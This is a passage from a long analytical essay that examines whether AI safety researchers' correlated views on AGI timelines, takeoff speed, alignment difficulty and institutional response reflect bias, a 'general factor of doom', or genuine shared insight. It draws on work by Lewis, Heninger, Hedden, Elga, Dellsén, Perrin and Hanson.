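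This argument is weaker for AI safety researchers. According to Joshi, the pressure to moderate one's opinions grows with the number of orthogonal questions and the strength of the clustering, and it shrinks if a few principles underlie all the answers. There are five impact variables, compared with Joshi's nine issues, and they are partly related. With five disagreements, the group with 95% accuracy in the calculation above would be right in all five about one time in seven. The measured correlations are also weaker. In Field's survey, no opinion correlated more strongly than 0.33 with the view that AGI is too far away to worry about, whereas Joshi reports correlations of 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of political issues. The eleven points of agreement between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" are an example of what Hedden describes, because a list of disputes between the two would have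 left them all out.

### Conclusions that suit the people who reach them

Huemer and Joshi's argument does not depend on whether the clusters bear on anyone's importance. In the AI case, the answers also favour the people who give them. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), calls convenient conclusions of this sort "surprising and suspicious convergence". He imagines an opera enthusiast named Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she is mainly interested in human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

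Lewis finds this surprising for a statistical reason. Suppose Eleanor scores a hundred possible donations on how much each does for the arts and how much it does for human welfare. If the two scores are unrelated, the best donation for the arts has a one-in-a-hundred chance of also being the best for welfare. More often, two worthwhile aims are weakly related, so a donation that does well on one probably does fairly well on the other. Even then, the same donation seldom comes top on both.

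The best option by one measure may not be the best by another, partly because of trade-offs at the extreme. People who can run fast can usually also throw far, because both depend on general fitness, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently, each at some expense to the other skill. Chance also plays a part. If donating to the opera does the most for the arts, many other donations will do nearly as much, and some of those will have other features that make them better for welfare. Similarly, a fast serve helps in tennis, but the players with the fastest serves are not the best players.

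Lewis allows that convergence sometimes happens without bias. If the only alternative to funding the opera were punching people in the face, funding the opera would be better on nearly any measure. With two options whose scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, the same option is best for both aims two times in three, but the probability falls as more options are added. Convergence is also less surprising if the two aims are very closely related, as with the 100 and 200 metres, or if a few options are far better than all the rest. Modest claims are also less suspicious than extreme ones. Lewis finds it plausible that a vegan diet is best for animals and generally better for health and the environment, though worse for taste, but is much more doubtful of anyone who says it is best on all four.

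Since this kind of coincidence is rare and enthusiasm is common, Eleanor has good reason to suspect that Oliver is biased. Lewis warns that Oliver could be biased and still be right. Eleanor should give Oliver's arguments less weight than they seem to deserve, because he has probably been selective, but in most cases she should keep listening to him.

Another clue to bias is a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it change. Lewis describes people who support charities for the global poor and then become convinced that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They ought at least to reconsider where to give, but some conclude that the same charities are also the best way to improve the far future. Lewis admits he has made such arguments himself, and he doubts that his decision to stay in medicine was based on the merits. He cannot think of good examples of this among people who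 work on far-future causes, a category that usually includes AI safety. He suggests that either he is biased or too few people have argued for those causes for the mistake to have shown up.

AI safety leaves plenty of room for biased reasoning, because most of the variables that affect impact can either raise or lower the estimate. A researcher with long timelines can say that safety work is valuable because there is time to lay the foundations, then later decide that AI is coming soon and say that the work is valuable because it is urgent. Both arguments may be sound. But if a change in timelines never lowers the estimate or alters the choice of project, the estimate probably does not depend on timelines. Outsiders can check for this in an individual researcher without having to decide when AI will arrive.

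Oliver might answer that his years in the opera have taught him things Eleanor does not know. Lewis proposes ways to tell such knowledge from bias. People who have it should do better than others on related questions, or should predict how informed opinion will change. Another test is to compare people who came to the opera before they thought much about human welfare with people who did the reverse. If the first group is more convinced of the opera's benefits, at least one group is letting the order affect its judgement.

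Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a related argument in "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided". In the passage that Stefan Schubert quotes, Yudkowsky accepts that the evidence may be one-sided on a simple question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, because strong evidence is by definition the kind one expects to find on only one side. But a complex action has many consequences, and there is no reason they should all be good, so someone who sees only advantages in a policy has probably not looked hard for the disadvantages.

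This point applies more directly to the decision to work on AI safety, which is an action with many effects, than to a view of any single impact variable. Gleave suspects that the AI safety community may have harmed the world so far, which is the kind of drawback one would expect. Researchers who can think of no way their work might do harm have reason to worry about their judgement, even if they are right about timelines and everything else. But a one-sided view of a single variable may be justified. The date of human-level AI is a question of fact, even if nobody can yet check the answer, and all the good evidence might favour an early date. Nor can we infer from this point how often the answers to several factual questions should favour the same group.

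### A general factor of doom

Lewis is mainly concerned with people who defend something they are already committed to. Jeffrey Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022) describes a different bias, in which someone's overall pessimism determines their answers to specific questions, even if they have no wish to matter.

Heninger got the idea from Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger's 2019 survey of climate experts. The experts who expected severe damage from climate change, and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it, were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberate attempts to cool the planet, than their less pessimistic colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards, because people who think the problem is serious and current remedies are failing should be more willing to investigate another one. Opinions on abortion and animal rights also go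 together in the opposite way from what the direct argument would suggest.

Heninger guessed that the experts had first formed a general sense of how bad climate change would be and then answered each question to match. He calls this a *general factor of doom*. It might come from thinking about one particular question, or from a person's temperament. He would prefer people to answer the specific questions independently, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the probability of disaster. He would not be surprised if few people did this, because it takes more effort.

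To detect a general factor of doom, he proposed asking questions that all concern the same danger but have no obvious connection with one another. For climate change, these might include how much one degree of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the people who gave gloomy answers to one question gave gloomy answers to all of them, that would be evidence of a general factor. He then listed nine questions for AI:

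1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How sudden will the takeoff be after that?
3. How fragile are good values? Would a slightly different ethical system be nearly as good, or far worse?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a system of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or shut it down?
6. Will simple alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones?
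7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for research that makes AI more capable?
9. How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

Heninger had a "vague impression" that many people's answers to these questions are correlated, but he said he had no good evidence for this. He accepted that some pairs of answers ought to be correlated, though people would disagree about which. He understood Christiano to believe that short timelines make a fast takeoff less likely. Someone else might expect a correlation among answers about how simple AGI is, and a separate one among answers about how hard it is to align anything, whether a machine or a government. With so many conflicting arguments of this kind, Heninger would be surprised if all nine answers were correlated. Some people who replied to him on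 LessWrong thought that most of them should be, because they depend on the same underlying model of AI.

Heninger suggested choosing a gloomy or hopeful answer to each question at random and seeing whether the combination describes a believable future, which anyone can do without a survey. If most of the 512 combinations are believable, people who consider only the uniformly gloomy and uniformly hopeful ones are neglecting nearly all the possibilities. His experience of the COVID-19 pandemic made him expect a mixture. He had been too pessimistic about vaccines, since it took only two days to design a good one, and too optimistic about public health agencies, which he thought were surprisingly willing to put politics before probabilities.

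Heninger compared the general factor of doom with two known biases. In the *halo effect*, a good opinion of one trait of a person or brand leads someone to think well of many of its other traits, and a bad opinion can do the reverse. *Mood affiliation* means judging an argument by how it affects the mood surrounding an issue. Someone who feels that AI is an emergency might reject a sound argument for longer timelines because it seems complacent. Heninger thought that the general factor of doom was more specific than these biases and felt less like an emotional response, since people have detailed arguments for the futures they predict. He found each of these futures plausible, but found it suspicious that people concentrate on so few of them and that these few tend to be either gloomy or hopeful in nearly every respect.

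None of his nine questions is about how much AI safety researchers can achieve, and general pessimism would make them gloomy about that as well. Berg and colleagues found that most alignment researchers did not think their field was on track, which fits a general factor of doom. One reader suggested instead that the climate experts already had a preferred solution and saw geoengineering as a rival to it. Attachment to a solution would better explain the higher estimate of impact, because it would make researchers pessimistic about regulation and ordinary engineering but confident in their own approach. A survey could separate these two biases by having researchers rate both their own kind of work and other people's. General pessimism should lower both ratings, while attachment should lower only the rating of other people's work.

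The data that Heninger did examine came from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. He picked three pairs of questions and looked for a correlation:

| When human-level AI arrives | Compared with |
|---|---|
| The year by which it is 50% likely | Probability that technological progress is ten times faster two years afterwards |
| Probability that it arrives within 20 years | Probability of vastly smarter AI within two years of it |
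| Probability that it arrives within 10 years | Probability of extinction because people lose control of it |

None of the pairs looked correlated. Heninger did not know whether this meant that the respondents had several detailed models of the future or lacked even a simple one. He thought the result was probably irrelevant to AI safety researchers, who were not the people surveyed. He mentioned a graph that circulated on Twitter, in which answers to two questions about doom did seem related, with many people near one extreme or the other. But the graph came with a warning that it was out of date and full of "huge outrageous errors", and he gave it little weight.

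The three comparisons would be a weak test even for machine learning researchers. All of them involve timelines, so none could show whether people who think alignment is hard also think governance is hard. Two compare timelines with what is effectively takeoff speed. The experts disagree about whether that correlation should be positive or negative, and opposite views among the respondents could cancel out. Few people may have answered both questions, too. AI Impacts said in 2025 that it asks most of its survey questions to a randomly chosen 5–50% of respondents. If two questions each went to a random half, only a quarter of the respondents would have seen both, and if each went to 5%, one in 400 would have.

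## The case that the pattern shows insight

Suppose a better survey found that AI safety researchers' answers to these questions were strongly correlated. Huemer and Joshi would advise the members of such a cluster to become less confident. Hedden argues that someone who discovers that they belong to a cluster should instead become more confident that they are right about everything, even if there is a rival cluster, because people who think for themselves tend to gather around the truth.

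### Independent thinkers and their followers

Hedden bases his argument on a simple model inspired by Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Under the theorem, if many people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is almost certainly right. Hedden extends this to a large population answering many orthogonal yes-or-no questions. Some people, picked at random, are potential opinion leaders. Everyone else has some probability of becoming a follower, who picks a leader at random and copies all of that leader's answers. The leaders and everyone who does not follow one are independent-minded.

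In the simplest version, all independent thinkers have the same probability of being right on every question. Hedden calls this their competence, and it is above one half. Whether one of them gets a question right has no bearing on whether another does, or on whether the same person gets the next question right. Answering the questions is therefore like tossing a biased coin once for each, with heads for a correct answer. If competence is *p* and there are *n* questions, the probability of any particular set of answers with *m* correct is

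*p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *m*)

Each extra mistake makes a set less likely, so the set with no mistakes is the likeliest. Hedden's own list of political issues has seven questions, which allow 128 different sets of answers. With competence of 0.6, the formula gives these figures:

| Wrong answers | Number of such sets | Probability of each set | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
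| 1 | 7 | 0.019 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.012 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.008 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.006 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

An independent thinker typically gets about four of the seven answers right, and fewer than three in a hundred get all seven. But the people who get four right are spread across 35 different sets of answers, while everyone who gets all seven right gives the same set. In a big enough population, the correct set is therefore more common than any other, and about 17 times as common as the set in which every answer is wrong.

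Followers form clusters too, around whatever their leaders happen to believe. Hedden concludes that if there are several clusters, one consists of independent thinkers who have found the truth and the rest consist of followers. People who learn that they are in a cluster have more reason to suspect that they have copied a leader, but also more reason to think that they are right about everything, because anyone who is right about everything is almost certainly in a cluster. If there are two clusters, the probability of being right on all seven questions rises from 2.8% to around 50% for someone who gives the most common set of answers in either cluster.

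Their confidence in each disputed answer should still fall. When the two clusters disagree on a question, one of them is wrong, and people who can't tell which should give their own answer a 50% chance instead of 60%. On questions where the clusters agree, their confidence should rise to nearly 100%. The whole set of answers can become more likely to be right while each disputed answer becomes less certain, because the answers are no longer independent. This cluster's core members are either right on every disputed question or wrong on all of them, depending on which cluster is the true one.

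This affects any estimate that multiplies several judgements together. In the invented example, the group's figure for each of the five impact variables was twice the outsider's, and we can assume that one of the two is correct on each question. If each of the group's answers has an independent 60% chance of being correct, the expected impact is 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, times the outsider's estimate. If instead there is a 50% chance that all five are correct and a 50% chance that none are, it is 16.5 times the outsider's estimate. On Hedden's reasoning, then, members of a cluster could have grounds to raise their estimate of their own impact while becoming less sure of every judgement behind it.

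### How much the model needs

Hedden's conclusion does not depend on most of the details. Competence can vary between people and between questions, provided it stays above one half. Followers can outnumber independent thinkers, and the rival clusters can result from groupthink or social pressure rather than from opinion leaders. Followers can also be rational. In the simplest version, copying a leader's answers is as accurate as working them out independently, and it is more accurate if leaders are more competent than other people. A newcomer to AI safety who adopts the opinions of experienced colleagues may be acting sensibly.

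The questions can also have more than two possible answers. Hedden replaces the coins with loaded dice and requires only that people be more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Someone choosing among six ranges of dates for human-level AI could be wrong most of the time and still meet this condition. But independent thinkers must still be more likely to choose the correct range than any other, which is a strong assumption when nobody has built the technology yet.

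People cannot use the model to work out which of two clusters is the true one, but Hedden suggests three kinds of evidence that might help. The most important is the direct evidence on each question, which he thinks still counts when people disagree. If it is good enough, someone can reasonably be much more than 50% confident in a disputed answer. Another is people's memory of how they formed their opinions. Anyone who remembers copying a leader is in a follower cluster, while someone who remembers working things out has strong but not decisive evidence of being in the true one. A researcher could easily misjudge this, because absorbing an argument from colleagues can feel much like discovering it.

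The remaining kind of evidence is the shape of the clusters. In the model, the true cluster is a cone, with the most people at the correct set of answers, somewhat fewer at each set with one mistake, and fewer still at each set with more. A follower cluster is a cylinder. Followers copy everything, so many people give exactly the same answers and few give nearly the same ones. Several of the safety researchers McLean interviewed mixed opinions from different clusters, so as a group they do not look like a cylinder. But Hedden points out that if followers copy each answer only with some probability, their cluster is also a cone.

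Hedden says the true cluster need not be large or well known, so it may be neither of the two main American parties. He reports Daniel Greco's suggestion that the parties' changes of position over time may be a reason to doubt that either one contains it. Hedden suspects that the model is unrealistic in many respects, but thinks it at least shows that clustering need not be suspicious. He claims that his main conclusion holds in the real world as long as there are plenty of independent people who do better than chance.

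### A field of a hundred people

Hedden assumes a population so large that the proportion of people giving each set of answers closely matches its probability. AI safety is a small field, and Berg and colleagues' survey of alignment researchers had only about 125 respondents. Among 100 independent thinkers with competence of 0.6, the model predicts about 2.8 people with the all-correct set and 1.9 with each of the seven neighbouring sets. These numbers are too small to show a cluster. The correct set would be the single most popular only about one time in eight, and a few thousand people would be needed for it to stand out reliably.

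If 20 people in a field of 100 give the same seven answers, most of them have probably followed someone, because independent thinking at this level of competence is very unlikely to produce that much agreement. In that case, their chance of being right on all seven questions is the same as that person's, which is 2.8%. Seeing that they agree therefore gives them no new reason to think they are right.

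The result would be different if people were much more competent. If each person were right 90% of the time, about 48 of the 100 would give the all-correct set and about five would give each neighbouring set, so the true cluster would be obvious. But people would need evidence of that competence before they could take the cluster to be correct, and for forecasts about AI the natural evidence is a record of predictions that others have checked.

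In a small field of independent people, counting the votes on each question separately is also a better method than looking for clusters of people who hold the same complete set of opinions. With competence of 0.6, the majority of 101 people is right on any one question about 98% of the time, and on all seven about 86% of the time. Under the model's assumptions, the size of a cluster therefore adds little to what the separate counts show.

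Both methods fail if one influence has misled nearly everyone. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken essay lowers everybody's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.4 on two of the seven questions. Even if nobody copies anyone else, the most popular set of answers in a large population will then have those two wrong, and the correct set will be less than half as popular. The cluster is still a cone, so its shape doesn't reveal the mistake. Many AI safety researchers read the same websites, including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a single persuasive mistake could reach most of the field.

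The model also does not easily explain why rival clusters would be nearly opposite. Hedden calculates that with competence of 0.6, followers should disagree with the core of the true cluster on about 40% of all questions, or two of the five impact variables. Only about one leader in a hundred would be wrong on all five. For political opinion, he can reply that people notice only the issues on which the parties disagree. That reply is less convincing for the impact variables, which are factors in a calculation and would matter even if everyone agreed about them. Pessimistic and optimistic accounts of AI differ on nearly all of them, so either the questions are related or something other than chance determines the answers.

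### Discounting people who are wrong about related questions

Members of both clusters can use Hedden's argument, so anyone who favours one side needs a reason to trust its judgement more. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga explains how disagreement itself might provide one.

Elga starts from a principle that seems to rule this out. Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish, and each is confident that a different horse won. Elga argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right. If one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right every time they disagreed, then after many disagreements that friend would conclude that they were the better judge, without ever learning who had won a race. Elga finds this absurd and calls the faulty method *bootstrapping*.

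The principle applies only to *peers*, so Elga denies that it requires us to suspend judgement on almost every controversial question, even though most of us have clever and well-informed friends who disagree with us. In his sense, someone is our peer on a question if, leaving aside our own reasoning about it, we think they are as likely as we are to be right when we disagree. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too. So even leaving aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann does not think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it.

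When Ann and Beth disagree about multiplication, Ann can judge Beth's reliability from Beth's training and past results without deciding what 5,243,324 times 922 is. On political questions, though, the evidence about a person's reliability is mostly their answers to related political questions. Elga even says that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make us more confident in our own answer.

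A safety researcher could apply the same reasoning to a sceptic. If the sceptic seems wrong about timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, the researcher has less reason to defer to them about how well companies will cope. The sceptic can make the same argument about the researcher.

Elga considers the objection that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions, and should treat the whole cluster as one large question on which Beth disagrees with her. He replies that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her ethical and political outlook that there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Similarly, we can sensibly ask what someone thinks of Jennifer Lopez apart from what they have read in the tabloids, but not apart from their belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on that belief.

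This reply may let Ann keep her opinion, but it gives her no reason to be more confident in it. If there is no fact about how reliable Beth would seem from neutral ground, there is presumably none about how reliable Ann would seem either. Elga also limits the reply to very deep disagreements. He thinks that if Ann and Beth differed only on abortion and a few related issues, Ann might well have to give Beth's opinion significant weight. The disagreement over AI seems closer to this milder case. The two sides that met in 2025 agreed on eleven substantial points about AI, so each has some common ground from which to judge the other.

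### How a cluster can certify itself

The more serious problem is that any cluster can use Elga's argument to dismiss its critics. Suppose Ann thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 50% of the time. They disagree on a yes-or-no question, and Ann is certain that her own answer is correct. A good judge would disagree with the correct answer 10% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, so Ann should now think there is a one in six chance that Beth is a good judge. After just two such disagreements, that chance falls to about 4%. If Beth starts from the same assumptions about Ann, she reaches the same low opinion of her, even though nobody has checked either woman's answers.

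Like the friend at the races, Ann goes wrong by judging other people's reliability against her own answers. If she were less than certain of those answers, each disagreement would also count against her own reliability. Once she discounts everyone who disagrees, most of her remaining peers already share her outlook. Elga acknowledges that the people we count as peers very often agree with us. He also accepts that if 99 peers have judged a question independently, their combined opinion should outweigh our own. Someone who combines these points could choose 99 like-minded people as peers, find that nearly all of them agree, and become almost certain.

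Distrust of this kind can also spread to unrelated questions. Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* argues that this is often rational for each individual. If someone is wrong about climate change, they have either reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence. People who make either mistake on one subject are somewhat more likely to make it on another, so others have a little more reason to doubt what they say about vaccines. The argument has limits, since being wrong about climate change is little reason to doubt what someone says about their own finances. But where it applies, people come to trust those who already agree with them and adopt more of their opinions, until answers to unrelated questions become correlated.

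Dellsén compares this with a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In Axelrod's model, people are more likely to copy a cultural trait from a neighbour who already shares other traits with them. The population divides into groups that have nothing in common with the groups next to them. Under some assumptions, a community of 10,000 ends up with only about two groups. Nobody in the simulation is better than anyone else at finding the truth, so two opposed clusters can develop even if neither has special insight.

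Dellsén's argument helps anyone who believes one cluster is right. Joshi asked what psychological flaw could make the other side consistently wrong about unrelated issues, and Dellsén replies that no flaw is needed if that side has relied on misleading sources. But people in either cluster can suspect the other's sources. Dellsén also thinks that behaviour reasonable for each individual may be bad for the community, because people stop talking to others who might teach them something.

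### Many routes to one number

Agreement can be very strong evidence. The standard scientific example is the agreement between different ways of obtaining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. According to Scientific American, the Austrian schoolteacher Josef Loschmidt made a related estimate in 1865 by using the theory of molecular motion to calculate how many particles a cubic centimetre of gas contains. Scientists still disagreed early in the twentieth century about whether molecules were real. In *Atoms*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1916) collected thirteen ways of obtaining Avogadro's number. One used a microscope and a stopwatch to follow tiny spheres in a liquid as molecules jostled them. Others relied on phenomena as different as the blue of the sky and radioactive decay.

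All thirteen of Perrin's procedures gave roughly the same value for the number of molecules. The usual explanation of why this was so persuasive, which *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* calls a "blunt rationale", is that agreement among thirteen independent procedures would be a highly improbable coincidence if molecules did not exist. Philosophers who have studied the case more closely still disagree about how the argument works. Castellani recounts in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment* that some interpret it as an inference to a common cause, while one critic thinks Perrin was really calibrating his methods.

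Castellani gives two usual conditions for a successful argument of this kind. The methods must have genuinely different starting points, and they must reach the result by varied and independent paths. The more independent checks there are, the less likely they are to all be wrong.

A group whose opinions all raise the estimate of its own impact has much weaker evidence than Perrin had, partly because agreement on a direction is more likely to happen by chance than agreement on a number. If each of his thirteen methods had been equally likely to give a result in any of ten ranges, the probability of all thirteen results falling in the same range by chance would be one in a trillion. If thirteen opinions were each equally likely to raise or lower an estimate, the probability of all of them moving it the same way by chance would be one in 4,096, and for five opinions it would be one in 16.

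A more important difference is that Perrin's methods all measured the same quantity, so they had to agree if they were accurate. The five impact variables are different quantities, and accurate judgements about them need not all differ from outsiders' judgements in the same direction. If one manufacturer's thermometers read higher than the weather service's in five different cities, it is natural to suspect that the manufacturer's run hot. The weather service's may instead read low, but the pattern alone isn't enough to show that.

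A single fault could hardly have distorted all thirteen of Perrin's results, since a badly calibrated microscope would not change the results of an experiment on radioactivity. But a wish to matter, or a mistaken belief about what intelligence is, could affect a researcher's judgement on every impact variable.

The population biologist Richard Levins recommended comparing scientific models that share some core assumptions but differ as widely as possible in the rest. If they all give the same result, it probably does not depend on the parts that differ. But as Castellani explains, Levins thought this strongly supported the result only if scientists also had confidence in the shared core. If twenty safety researchers start from the same assumption about AI and reach the same conclusion in twenty different ways, they have shown that the conclusion does not depend on any one line of reasoning,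 but they have not tested the assumption.

Safety researchers could get evidence more like Perrin's by estimating a single impact variable with several methods that do not share assumptions. An early date for human-level AI would be more credible if a forecaster extrapolating from the performance of AI systems and an economist studying investment and productivity had reached it without knowing each other's answer. Their agreement would support that date but would provide little evidence about how hard alignment is or how well governments will cope.

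## The case that the opinions share one underlying model

Several readers who replied to Heninger's essay did not think his questions were separate. One wrote that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) ought to be heavily correlated, and was a little surprised that people's opinions on them don't correlate more. On this view, researchers who answer every question pessimistically may simply be consistent, and scattered answers need more explanation than uniform ones.

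Part of this claim is true almost by definition. People base their p(doom) partly on the impact variables, so it should correlate with timelines even if timelines have no bearing on alignment difficulty. The more useful part of the reply is about how the variables affect one another. Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare, and a sudden takeoff leaves it less time to react and correct mistakes. Timelines and takeoff speed also both depend on how much computation it takes to train an AGI. The less it takes, the sooner AGI comes and the faster the takeoff is.

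### One belief behind many opinions

Another reader suggested that most of the pessimistic cluster could come from the single belief that AGI is an "attractor state", which current lines of research will fall into by default and with relatively little warning. Someone who believes this will expect AGI to arrive suddenly, and to arrive soon because nobody has to discover anything unusual to reach it. Alignment then looks harder, because researchers won't know when they'll need a solution, and a first failure looks worse, because the AI will already be very capable. Coordination also looks harder if a company can build AGI almost by accident.

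The same reader listed four other pessimistic opinions that this belief does not explain:

- Warning incidents will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will put huge resources into building AGI, even if others try seriously to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which does only particular tasks, makes no strategic difference.
- The cost of computing will keep falling at about the usual rate.

If AGI comes suddenly, warnings may be rare or come too late, but that is no reason to think people would ignore one. The opinion about computing is easier to connect with the rest, because cheaper computing is a reason to expect AGI sooner. The reader thought a broader belief that everything is hard to align, including institutions and civilisations, might explain some of the other opinions, but still found the case for strong correlations "iffy".

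The person who had argued for heavy correlation basically agreed. In theory, these four opinions should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff speed, so measuring the actual correlation would show how much bias there is. This seems a better test for a general factor of doom than Heninger's original nine questions, because the shared model predicts little correlation here.

Someone who defends the idea of a single model may still give a mixture of hopeful and pessimistic answers. Another person who replied said that their answers to most of Heninger's nine questions were correlated because the questions probe the same model from different directions. They leaned towards short timelines and a fast takeoff, expected corrigibility to be hard, and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But they did not expect it to be hard to teach an AI a system of values,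 and they thought good governance would be relatively easy to design, though hard to enforce. They also thought that simple alignment failures were already happening, which is the hopeful answer to that question, but expected people to learn too little from them.

One belief can also underlie the optimistic cluster. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them fairly specific, plus many small details that an animal or machine has to get right. If that is correct, progress should come mainly in small steps. In 2019 Hanson therefore expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, expected problems to become apparent before it was too late, and thought that most work on them should wait.

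Hanson's argument also links how suddenly AGI arrives to the chance that it arrives early. Suppose that AGI is two centuries away on average. If it will come in a single lump that could arrive at any time, it has a one-in-200 chance of arriving each year and about a 10% chance within twenty years, which Hanson agreed would be a reason to start work now. If it will come through many small steps, it might take two centuries give or take 10%, and the chance within twenty years is negligible. Two people can therefore expect AGI at the same date on average but disagree about whether early work is worthwhile, because they disagree about how lumpy progress is.

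Hanson's model and the attractor model each make a whole set of opinions coherent, so coherence doesn't help us choose between them. A shared model does counter the charge that a group's members judged each question by how it made them feel. But if the model is wrong, it will cause a shared error on every question it affects, and its followers' agreement on five questions then provides little more evidence than their agreement on one.

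### Which links hold on the direct evidence

Four of the impact variables describe the world outside the group, and they form six pairs. For each pair, there is some reason to think that a pessimistic answer about one variable makes a pessimistic answer about the other more likely, and usually also a reason to think it makes one less likely.

| Pair | Reason for pessimistic answers to go together | Reason for them not to |
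|---|---|---|
| Timelines and takeoff speed | An AGI that is easy to build comes both soon and suddenly | Useful early systems speed up research, so a gradual takeoff brings AGI closer |
| Timelines and alignment difficulty | Researchers have less time to improve their methods | AI that comes soon will probably resemble systems they can already study |
| Timelines and others' coping | Governments have less time to prepare | Companies may find it easier to coordinate now than later |
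| Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty | Researchers cannot practise on slightly weaker systems | Some methods may not need such practice |
| Takeoff speed and others' coping | Institutions have no time to respond to warnings | A precaution adopted in advance would still work |
| Alignment difficulty and others' coping | A harder problem demands more of institutions | Frequent failures may alarm people into acting |

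The most secure links are those from takeoff speed to the difficulty of alignment and to how well others will cope. Learning from small failures and passing laws both take time, whatever one thinks of engineers or politicians. The possible exceptions in the right-hand column weaken these links but don't reverse them.

Short timelines make it harder for others to cope for the same reason, but the link is weaker because governments with decades to prepare may not use the time. Short timelines could make alignment harder or easier. In the Hanson interview, Bergal mentioned the common argument that if AGI is near, it may look like current machine-learning systems with a few new capabilities, so people can do useful work on those systems now. Short timelines would then make alignment easier.

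Alignment difficulty and the competence of institutions have the weakest direct connection. Experiments on neural networks are hardly evidence about legislatures, even if calling both problems "alignment" makes them sound alike. The two are connected if competence means the ability to cope with AI alignment in particular, since a society that could manage an easy problem might fail at a hard one. But then someone who thinks alignment is hard can expect a bad outcome without having a low opinion of governments in general.

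The remaining variable is the group's own work, and pessimism about the other questions is mostly a reason to expect less from that work. The shared model therefore explains quite well why people are pessimistic about several things at once. But a high estimate of the group's own effectiveness requires a further belief, such as that the problem is mathematical and the group has the right mathematicians.

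### Whether a gradual takeoff shortens timelines

The link that safety researchers have argued about most is between timelines and takeoff speed, and they disagree even on whether shorter timelines go with a faster or a slower takeoff. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a gradual takeoff is more likely than a sudden one, because somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of an AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that version would already transform the economy. Christiano also claimed that a slower takeoff means faster progress. If AI systems become useful before they reach human level, they can speed up research and development, so human-level AI arrives sooner.

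A forecasting model by Tom Davidson includes this effect by letting AI automate some hardware and software research before AGI exists, which shortens the forecast timelines. The resulting takeoff is continuous but fast. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

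In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that the wording of Christiano's claim seemed disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large impact to come further from the present.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right because they make different comparisons. Suppose that, without help from AI, researchers would need ten years to build AGI if it is easy and forty if it is hard. In the hard case, they have useful but weaker AI systems for much of that time, which cut the forty years to thirty. Christiano compares thirty years with forty, so the gradual path is quicker, while Yudkowsky compares thirty with ten, so the world with the gradual takeoff still reaches AGI later.

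Someone who doesn't know how hard AGI is should therefore associate a gradual takeoff with later dates, unless early AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the difference in difficulty. In the replies to Heninger, the commenter who defended heavy correlation thought early AI doesn't speed up research that much, and vaguely remembered Christiano agreeing in conversation that AI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff. The relationship is easy to get backwards, and another reader assumed that "slower takeoff causes shorter timelines" was a typo.

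*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argues that short timelines make a gradual takeoff more likely, partly because of *compute overhang*, the stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but have not yet used. A moratorium on large training runs, for example, would let the overhang grow, and AI might improve abruptly when the moratorium ended. One critic of this view reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if AGI comes within a few years, companies will have spent far less on computing than they could, so the overhang will still be large.

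These disputes allow more than one coherent combination of views. Someone persuaded by the argument about overhangs can expect short timelines with a gradual takeoff, while someone who holds the attractor belief would expect short timelines with little warning. A pessimistic answer about timelines therefore doesn't logically entail a pessimistic answer about takeoff speed. If nearly everyone in a group gives both, its members probably share a view of how the two are linked.

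### Asking people for their reasons

Near the end of the interview, Hanson suggested asking people who think AI risk is large, and who know many others who think so too, "Do you know anybody who agrees with you for the same reasons?" They could also estimate what percentage of those others share their reasons. He had recently run a Twitter poll that offered four reasons why democracy is good, and the votes were spread fairly evenly among them, so people who agreed that democracy is good evidently had different reasons for thinking so.

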